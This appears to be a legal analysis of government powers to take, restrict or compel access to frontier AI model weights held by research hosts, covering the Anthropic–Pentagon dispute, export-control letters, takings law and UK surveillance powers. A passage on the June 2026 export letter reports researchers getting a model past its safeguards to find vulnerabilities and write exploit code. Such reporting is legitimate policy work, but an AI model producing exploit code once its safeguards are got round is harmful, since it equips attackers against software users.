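The government came close to testing Title I on a frontier developer in February 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

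Hegseth took a different course on Friday. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. The Pentagon would phase Claude out over six months. Within a week, the government had gone from treating Claude as indispensable to treating it as too dangerous to keep.

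Hegseth also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. If that ban had held, a university with Pentagon research contracts might have had to choose between those contracts and holding Claude's weights. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that the law let the Pentagon control its own purchases and some subcontracts, but not its contractors' private dealings.

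Two laws allow such designations, and the Pentagon relied on both, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. One law covers only Defense Department contracts and gives the company no notice. The other, a 2018 law on supply chain security, can extend to the whole government, and challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Before this dispute, the only publicly reported use of either law was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

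Anthropic won the first case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, a federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that the supply chain risk designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's position in the contract talks, and was not based on a credible threat. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, quotes the finding as "unlawful retaliation."

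It lost the second on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing military operation. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more AI regulation. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

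The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and its contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). A host with no defence contracts could go on studying a deposited copy, but a university host with defence contracts would need to keep the model out of its Pentagon projects.

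### Threats that never become orders

Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether the Act could force Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein wrote before the deadline that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Anthropic held out, which led to a designation and months of litigation. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, though they may have had commercial reasons.

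A research institute would be easier to pressure, especially if it depended on federal grants. If an official calls and mentions the Act, the director may decide that cooperating is safer than waiting for an order. The developer would then be worse off than under a formal order, because it would have no order to challenge and the government could say the host had handed over the weights voluntarily.

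A host that gives in to informal government pressure might even escape liability. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over late deliveries of jets during the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court accepted that informal government pressure to put military orders first could excuse the manufacturer's delays. A host could cite the case, but disclosing a trade secret is very different from delivering aircraft late, and the manufacturer's contract had its own clause on delays caused by the government.

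### Can the government simply take the weights?

The president cannot seize private property just because he thinks national defence requires it. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress.

Congress has left some narrow powers in place. Under the Military Selective Service Act, the president can order goods for the armed forces from a plant "or other facility" that can produce them, and take over the facility if its operator refuses. This power would apply to a research institute only if a court accepted that the institute produces something the law covers, which is doubtful.

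The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader but serves a different purpose. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If a company in Paris deposited weights with a Massachusetts host, a blocking order could prevent the host from using or returning them, but it wouldn't make the government their owner. The Act allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack, and only from the foreign persons or countries involved.

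An American developer's weights are harder to block, because the government would need to identify a foreign interest in them. It might point to foreign shareholders, but a minority shareholding would be a weak basis for claiming an interest in the company's weights. Anthropic's investors, for example, include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that weights qualify. Judges may be receptive to such arguments. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act's power to regulate imports did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the justices said the rule that vast powers need clear wording applies to emergency laws too.

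### Would the developer be paid?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The main authority on secret information is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use the data when considering competitors' applications, and publish some of it.

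The Supreme Court held that trade secrets protected by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment. Their value comes from the owner's ability to exclude others, which disclosure destroys. But Monsanto had a good claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. For later data, it knew the terms in advance and accepted them in return for the right to sell pesticides. The Court also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

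A developer's claim would resemble the successful part of Monsanto's, because the developer keeps the weights secret, deposits them under a strict agreement, and doesn't hand them to the government in return for a licence. The claim would be strongest if officials gave the weights to a rival company or published them. It would be less certain if an agency ran its copy in secret, because Monsanto complained that the taking benefited Monsanto's competitors. A developer could not expect a judge to stop a lawful taking just because it preferred the weights to compensation.

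Different compensation rules apply when the government seizes property as evidence. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court refused compensation to an innocent company whose medicines expired while prosecutors held them for a criminal case. If agents copied a developer's weights under a warrant, the developer would probably get nothing for the seizure itself, but it might have a claim if the government later used that copy for defence work.

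Courts normally award fair market value, based on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. This standard is hard to apply when the owner still has a copy of the weights, because the drive holding the seized copy is worth only a few hundred dollars. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) offers a partial guide. The army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War and later returned it, and the Supreme Court held that the owner deserved payment for the customers it had lost as well as rent for the plant.

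Take a model that would earn its developer $3 billion in profit over the rest of its commercial life, including $200 million from federal agencies. If the agencies use the seized copy and stop buying, the developer loses $200 million. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the government's copy leaks, and that a leak would wipe out half of the remaining $2.8 billion:

$200 million + (0.05 × $1.4 billion) = $270 million.

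If the copy does leak, the loss is $1.6 billion. A court might well award the $200 million but reject the extra $70 million for the risk of a leak as speculative, leaving the developer to bear that risk until a leak happened. The model could be obsolete by the time the developer won. Even so, the prospect of paying compensation gives officials a reason to hesitate before taking weights.

### What the bills in Congress would add

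Three major proposals before Congress in December 2026 would create powers designed for AI. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer would need to know whether placing weights with a host counts as a release. If it does, the government could block the deposit, and researchers might have to wait for the same approval as the public.

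The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If evaluators could study models there, officials would have less reason to seek a host's copy for safety testing, although a defence agency that wanted a model for its own operations would still turn to the Defense Production Act. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could make them warier of letting a host's researchers alter a model. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

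## Can export rules freeze a deposit or shut out foreign researchers?

Export rules can freeze a deposit and shut out foreign researchers, and the US Commerce Department can impose them with a single letter. In June 2026 the department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new Claude models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours. The department's legal case was doubtful, partly because Anthropic's customers only exchanged text with the models. The department would have a stronger case against a host whose researchers handle the weights directly.

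### How a licence requirement follows a file

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover civilian goods, software and technology, many of which also have military uses. They can require a licence for several kinds of transaction:

- An export sends an item out of the United States.
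- A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer changes its user or its use within one foreign country.
- A deemed export releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a German colleague in Boston counts as an export to Germany, and giving it to him in Toronto counts as a deemed re-export. The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but includes organisations incorporated abroad.

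The regulations still apply to US-origin items after they leave the country, because a buyer in a friendly country could otherwise pass them to someone the original seller could not supply. They also apply to everything inside the United States, wherever it came from. If a company in Paris deposits its weights in Massachusetts, sending that copy back to Paris is an export.

Most exports don't need a licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and an unlisted item usually needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted organisation or certain military users. Whether a deposit needs a licence therefore depends mainly on whether BIS has listed weights or has written to someone about them.

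### The control on weights that never took effect

BIS first listed weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It put them in a new category, 4E091, if developers had used more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train them. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A one-trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

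6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations.

According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule required a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would presume that it should refuse one. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, notes that a companion provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology. But the rule exempted eligible organisations in 18 close allies, including Canada and Britain, so a host in Toronto or London might have received the weights without a licence. A university in Singapore would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

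The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before some of its requirements took effect. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so lawyers had to advise clients about a category that nobody applied.

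The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and notes that BIS never enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removes category 4E091. BIS kept a few parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but they concern chips.

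The list therefore no longer has a category for AI model weights. This helps hosts only to a limited extent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the rescission left the underlying legal powers intact. BIS can still send one company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for named exports, whether or not the items are on the list.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

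On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI that directed agencies to set up a voluntary process. Developers could use it to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and to agree on "trusted partners" for early access. The order imposed no licence requirements.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

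The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company later tested could reproduce the exploit, including some much weaker ones.

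On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", including by deemed export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

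Lutnick relied on two powers, neither of them from the executive order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

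*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, cites an export control expert who said Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before. The military-intelligence rule is aimed at particular countries, such as Russia, and Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person. That group includes people with no apparent connection to those countries' military intelligence, such as a Canadian engineer in Vancouver.

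Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the Act, and what criteria he would use to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so a company can receive a restriction faster than it can get permission to work under it.

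On 26 June Lutnick loosened the restriction on Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic did not need a licence to supply the model to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

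Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after they took effect. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as confirming that this included deemed exports. Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller model that screens requests) to block the technique Amazon reported. According to the broadcaster DW, Anthropic had also promised to look proactively for security risks. It restored access on 1 July.

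Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working in Canada. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Its complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court has decided whether the letter was lawful.

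A host that sued would face the same timing problem, since Commerce can withdraw a letter before a judge rules. It would also have fewer arguments than in most disputes with a federal agency, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the ordinary law on judicial review of agency decisions. The host could mainly claim that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

The letter could well become a precedent even though it lasted less than three weeks. Asked in July whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the executive order, which makes that voluntary process much less voluntary. One advantage for a host is that the letter didn't stop Anthropic from announcing it the same evening, so a developer and a host could discuss such a letter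 openly.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The main legal objection to the June letter is that Anthropic wasn't exporting anything. A customer in Berlin who uses Claude receives answers but never the weights. BIS has held since 2009 that this kind of remote use is not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a company could host software on a US server for foreign users as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

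Legislators seem to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to settle a doubt.

Commerce has two possible replies and has not had to defend either in court. One is that access to a model might amount to a release of its technology if distillation can transfer the model's abilities. Distillation means asking a model a huge number of questions and training an imitation on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply unconvincing. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough for a release, because a release has to reveal the technology.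 The regulations also exclude object code (the version of a program that a computer executes) from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

The other reply is that the answers themselves are technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and instructions for a hacking tool might qualify if the tool is controlled. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. The argument is much stronger for particular answers than for every conversation with a model. Lutnick's letter named the models but no category of answers.

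The November chip rule doesn't settle whether a login is an export. It regulates remote computing by requiring a licence for the chips that go into a data centre, and BIS could require that without claiming that a login is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position without abandoning it.

### Why weights are easier to control

If a host gives a foreign researcher a copy of the weights, most of these objections no longer apply. The researcher can run the model elsewhere, without safeguards or monitoring, for as long as suitable hardware exists. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review also concludes that access to weights is probably a release, and its doubts about the June letter mostly concern people who never see the weights.

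A host could still argue that weights are more like object code than technology, because nobody can read them and a computer uses them to produce an answer. If a court agreed, giving weights to a foreign person inside the United States would not be a deemed export, though sending them abroad would still be an export. BIS would probably argue that weights are technology, since it classified them that way in 2025 under the now-defunct category 4E091. In BIS's numbering, E marks technology and D marks software.

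To treat the weights as technology, Commerce would also have to identify the controlled item they are necessary to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown observes that the June letter never identified such an item for Anthropic's models. The same omission would be just as much of a problem in a letter about weights.

Much of the research at a host requires more access than a chat window gives but less than a copy of the weights. A foreign scientist who submits prompts is in the same position as an API customer. One who studies activations and gradients learns more about the model's inner workings, and BIS could more easily call that a release. If a scientist's login would let her copy the weights but she never does, the 2016 explanation suggests that no release has happened, although the host would need good logs to prove that she didn't copy them.

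### A US host with ten researchers

Suppose an institute in Massachusetts holds a California developer's weights and has ten researchers. Six are US citizens or permanent residents. The other four, from Canada, Germany, India and China, are in the country on visas. Normally all ten can work with the weights, as long as none has ties to a blacklisted organisation or a prohibited military user.

Then a letter with the June wording arrives. The host can keep the weights, because storing them in Massachusetts is not an export. The original delivery from California wasn't one either, since it went from one American organisation to another. The six citizens and permanent residents can keep using the weights. The other four, even the Canadian, have to stop until Commerce grants a licence. Under a listed control, the four might be treated differently from one another, because BIS usually sets licence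 requirements by country.

The four would probably have to stop sending prompts as well. Even if the host believed that prompts were lawful, few directors would want to risk being wrong, because a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

The host has an advantage over Anthropic. It knows its ten researchers by name, so it can lock out four of them that evening without shutting down the model. It may still lose more than 40% of its work. For example, if the Indian researcher is the only engineer who can keep the processors running, all work stops. The six who remain also can't share weights or unpublished technical details about the model with the other four in a group meeting.

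A partial exemption might not help visiting researchers. The June exemption covered named organisations and their foreign "employees", but a scientist visiting from a German university is not the host's employee. The host could apply for licences, but the government can take up to 90 days to decide or escalate an application. Anthropic, which had a valuation above $900 billion and daily contact with officials, got its restriction lifted in 18 days. Even that delay would take up over 40% of a six-week research visit.

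Commerce might also write only to the developer. An "is informed" letter binds the person it notifies, so the host could argue that the letter doesn't affect its own researchers. Relying on this argument would be risky, because the regulations also punish anyone who helps another person break them, and the developer would almost certainly tell the host to stop.

A host that admitted only US citizens to avoid the problem would go further than the regulations require, because permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum also count as US persons. It could also break employment law, which generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over these groups unless another law requires it.

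### The same institute in Toronto

The same institute, with the same ten people, could instead be based in Toronto and incorporated in Canada. If the letter arrived before the weights did, the developer couldn't start the deposit without a licence to send them.

If the weights are already in Toronto when the letter arrives, keeping them is not a new export, and the host can go on using them for the agreed purpose. The six Americans and US permanent residents can probably keep working with them. Giving the German, Indian and Chinese researchers access would be a deemed re-export to another country, and the host would need a licence. The regulations exempt some releases to a foreign organisation's permanent staff, but a visiting scientist would rarely qualify, and the letter might override the exemption.

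The Canadian's status is harder to determine. The ordinary definition of a deemed re-export doesn't cover a Canadian who receives technology in Canada, but Lutnick's wording applied to any foreign person, wherever located. Read broadly, the letter would stop almost all research at a real institute in Toronto, because most of its employees would be Canadian.

The letter would also prevent the developer from sending a newer checkpoint without a licence, and the host from copying the weights to a second site in London. The host could still delete the weights or return them to California, since sending an item back to the United States is not a re-export.

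The US government would find it harder to enforce the letter in Canada, because it can't send agents into a building in Toronto and Canadian courts don't normally enforce American penalties. But it can punish the developer, and it can blacklist the institute, which would cut off its supply of US chips and software. A research host that runs large models can't do without those for long, so the institute would probably comply.

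Encryption can delay the export. Under the regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology isn't an export if the technology is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A developer could therefore store encrypted weights in Toronto without exporting them. The export would happen when the developer released the key so that the institute could run the model. If a letter arrived before then, the institute would have a file it couldn't use.

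### Why the research exclusions may not cover weights

Universities are used to sharing their work with foreign colleagues without a licence, because the export regulations exclude published information and the results of fundamental research. These exclusions would cover much of what a host produces, but probably not the weights.

Technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a journal, in a library or on a website. Open-weight models qualify, but deposited weights don't, because the developer keeps them secret and the host promises to do the same. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published technology as a defence in June, since so many people had access to the models. A host holding a single confidential copy could hardly make that argument.

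The fundamental research exclusion covers technology that arises from research and that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish. The regulations include a note that the exclusion doesn't apply to controlled technology the researchers receive in order to do the research. In a materials laboratory, a paper about a new alloy may be free of controls even though the furnace manual isn't. Similarly, scientists can present a paper on how a model represents chemical formulas at a conference in Vienna, but the weights they studied remain subject to the regulations.

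Fine-tuned copies fall on the controlled side of this line. They are a product of the research, but nobody intends to publish them, because they contain almost all of the developer's model. If a German visitor fine-tunes a deposited model in Massachusetts and takes the result home, she has exported it, even if the original model came from a company in Berlin.

The deposit agreement can affect the exclusion too. The regulations let a research sponsor review a paper to make sure it doesn't accidentally disclose proprietary information. If the developer can veto papers for any reason, the researchers are not free to publish, and their unpublished results may come under the regulations. Many interpretability findings would still need no licence as long as the control list doesn't cover them. But a letter about the model could change that, and the host would then have to work out which of its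 notes and files reveal the model's technology.

### Chips for a host in Singapore

A foreign host also needs processors, and the November rule requires anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil to get a licence. BIS chose these countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted elsewhere, and the commerce secretary can add more countries.

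Suppose a Singapore university agrees to host a California developer's model. No export control on weights is in force, so the developer can normally send them without a licence, but the university's supplier needs a licence to ship the machines that run them. Morrison Foerster explains that this requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries, so the university can't avoid it by buying used machines from a local company. Renting time on machines already installed in Singapore would probably avoid it, since the chips aren't transferred, but the weights would then be stored on a commercial company's hardware.

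The rule exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting. A Singapore branch of an American institute might therefore get chips without a licence when a local university could not. But American courts could reach that branch more easily through its parent.

A separate part of the rule applies worldwide. It requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to organisations with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the figures it works with. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

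12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A research host needs far fewer H100s than the threshold. A two-terabyte model fills the memory of 25 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. A host might use 32 to leave room for computation, which is about 4% of the threshold. It would stay well below the threshold even if it gave all its capacity to visitors from a Beijing university.

The host could still face delays because of its landlord's other customers. If it rents space in a commercial data centre that also serves large Chinese customers, the threshold applies to the total computing power the centre provides to those customers, including through linked sites. The control also covers changes of use after delivery, so a data centre that was acceptable when the host moved in could later need a licence because of a contract with another customer. The host might then have to wait for new chips until BIS granted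 the licence.

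## What could Britain, the European Union or China demand of a host?

Britain could secretly copy weights held by a host in London and could order the host to help British intelligence agencies. The European Commission can demand access to advanced models only from developers, so a host in the European Union faces more risk from the member state where it keeps its servers. Of the three, China would face the fewest legal obstacles to demanding weights.

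### Britain's equipment interference warrants

The equipment interference warrant is the British power that best fits stored weights. It lets officials hack or tamper with a computer to get data from it. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the data can be communications, data about the equipment or "any other information". Officials would therefore not need to argue that weights are a communication, an argument US agencies would have to make under Section 702.

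A warrant can cover all the equipment in a particular building. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) counts hard disks and USB drives as equipment, so a warrant can cover weights kept on offline machines. To get those weights, officials would have to enter the building or get help from someone inside.

The intelligence services and Defence Intelligence apply for warrants to a cabinet minister, who must decide personally. The intelligence services can cite national security, serious crime, or economic interests that bear on national security, while Defence Intelligence can cite only national security. Police chiefs can issue warrants themselves, mainly for serious crime. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve each warrant before it takes effect, or within three working days if it is urgent.

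The commissioner must consider whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. If GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, only wanted a better model, the commissioner could ask why it didn't buy access or approach the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models by agreement with developers. A warrant would be easier to justify if GCHQ suspected one of the host's researchers of spying, or if the weights came from a hostile state.

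The Act requires officials to make as few copies as they need and to destroy them when no grounds for keeping them remain. But officials can keep a copy that is "likely to become" necessary for national security, so they could hold a capable model's weights for a long time. They can also give a copy to a foreign government, under whatever equivalent safeguards the minister considers appropriate. Britain could therefore pass the weights to the US government even if the developer had avoided a US host because of American demands.

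Anyone who learns of a warrant while helping to carry it out must keep it secret, and a knowing breach carries up to five years in prison. The host can talk to its lawyers, and it can tell the developer if the agency that holds the warrant agrees. The Act also permits disclosures for legal proceedings. A host might argue that this lets it involve the developer in a challenge, but few directors would risk prison to test that argument. The host can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases, often partly in secret.

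Police who want the weights only as evidence will usually need a circuit judge's order, because the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 treats material that a business holds in confidence as "special procedure material". The host usually gets notice and a hearing, which an American host wouldn't get before a search warrant.

### Can Britain make the host help?

Agencies can ask anyone to help carry out an equipment interference warrant, but only a "telecommunications operator" has an enforceable duty to help. The definition, in the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, covers anyone who controls a system in Britain that exists to transmit communications. The system need not serve the public, and "communications" include data of any kind and signals between machines. A host with an ordinary office network probably qualifies. Government lawyers could even argue that an offline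 cluster qualifies, since its processors exchange data.

An operator must take every reasonably practicable step that the agency specifies, so a host with the decryption key would probably have to use it. A separate law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets officials who have lawfully obtained an encrypted file order a person with the key to decrypt it. If only the developer has the key, neither law can make the host decrypt the weights.

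A technical capability notice requires an operator to maintain the ability to carry out future warrants, for example by being able to remove its own encryption. Officials still need a warrant to collect data. A research host is probably too small to receive the most worrying kinds of notice, those about interception and equipment interference, because *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* bar them for operators that serve no more than 10,000 people. A host with 200 visiting scientists is far below that limit, but the cloud company that rents it servers may be far above it.

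A developer with millions of British users is above the limit too, which matters if it holds the keys to the deposited weights. The government can give a notice to a company abroad, but British courts can enforce it there only if it concerns interception or communications data (records of who communicated, when and how), not equipment interference. A California developer with no British office could therefore ignore a notice about its keys, though this would strain its relations with the government.

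The national security notice has no such size limit. It can require any operator in Britain to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including providing "services or facilities" to help an intelligence service work more effectively. Running a deposited model on GCHQ's prompts fits those words well. The main limit is that the minister can't give a notice mainly to make the host do something that needs a warrant, so it would be a poor way to get a copy of the weights. The government must contribute to the host's costs. The Act also makes the required conduct lawful "for all purposes", which would make it hard for the developer to sue.

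Before giving either kind of notice, the minister must consult the recipient and get a Judicial Commissioner's approval. A notice lasts two years unless the minister renews it. The recipient can't disclose it without the minister's permission. The recipient can ask the minister to review the notice and doesn't have to comply in the meantime, but it can't change the service or system concerned in ways that would reduce its ability to help with future warrants. A host that deleted the weights or gave up its key during a review might break this rule.

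### The Apple notice

Apple's dispute with the British government shows how long a challenge can take. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to maintain access to data that customers worldwide stored on iCloud. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature prevented such access by keeping the encryption keys on customers' devices. Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain.

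Apple challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April 2025 refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a page about the campaign group's own related claim, the *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed, and Apple had to start again in July 2026.

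The tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". It found that Britain's adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they couldn't learn elsewhere, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It will hear that question in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the notice was first reported.

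The tribunal's reasoning would not help a small host much. Apple's notice had already leaked, and American politicians had discussed it in public. A notice to a research institute might never leak, and the government would then have a much better argument for secrecy.

The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) also quotes a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress. If a company of Apple's size needed permission to talk to its own legislators, a host should expect to need permission before contacting the developer.

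### Britain's control over transfers

Britain can also block or restrict the deposit itself under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which covers "qualifying assets" as well as company takeovers. These assets include trade secrets, algorithms and software. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, and use includes altering it. An agreement that lets a host run and fine-tune a model would therefore give the host control of an asset under the Act.

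The Act applies only if the asset has a link to Britain, but the link can be slight. If a California developer sells access to its model in Britain, the Act could apply even when the developer deposits the weights with a host in Singapore. An order can govern conduct abroad only by British nationals, residents and organisations, or by anyone doing business in Britain. It could therefore bind the developer even if the Singapore host had no connection to Britain.

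The minister can call in a deposit for review if they reasonably suspect that it creates a national security risk. They must do so within six months of learning of the deposit and within five years of the deposit itself. The review can take 30 working days plus another 45, about 15 weeks in total, or longer if the parties agree. An interim order can stop the host from using the weights during the review. A final order can require or forbid particular acts, put a supervisor in charge of an activity, and bar people from disclosing the order's contents.

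In July 2022 the British government blocked its first deal under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The government might similarly order a host to exclude certain researchers or return the weights to the developer. An order to give the government a copy would be harder to justify, because an order has to reduce a risk that the deposit created. The Act also lets the minister demand information, but only for the minister's functions under the Act and only if the demand is proportionate.

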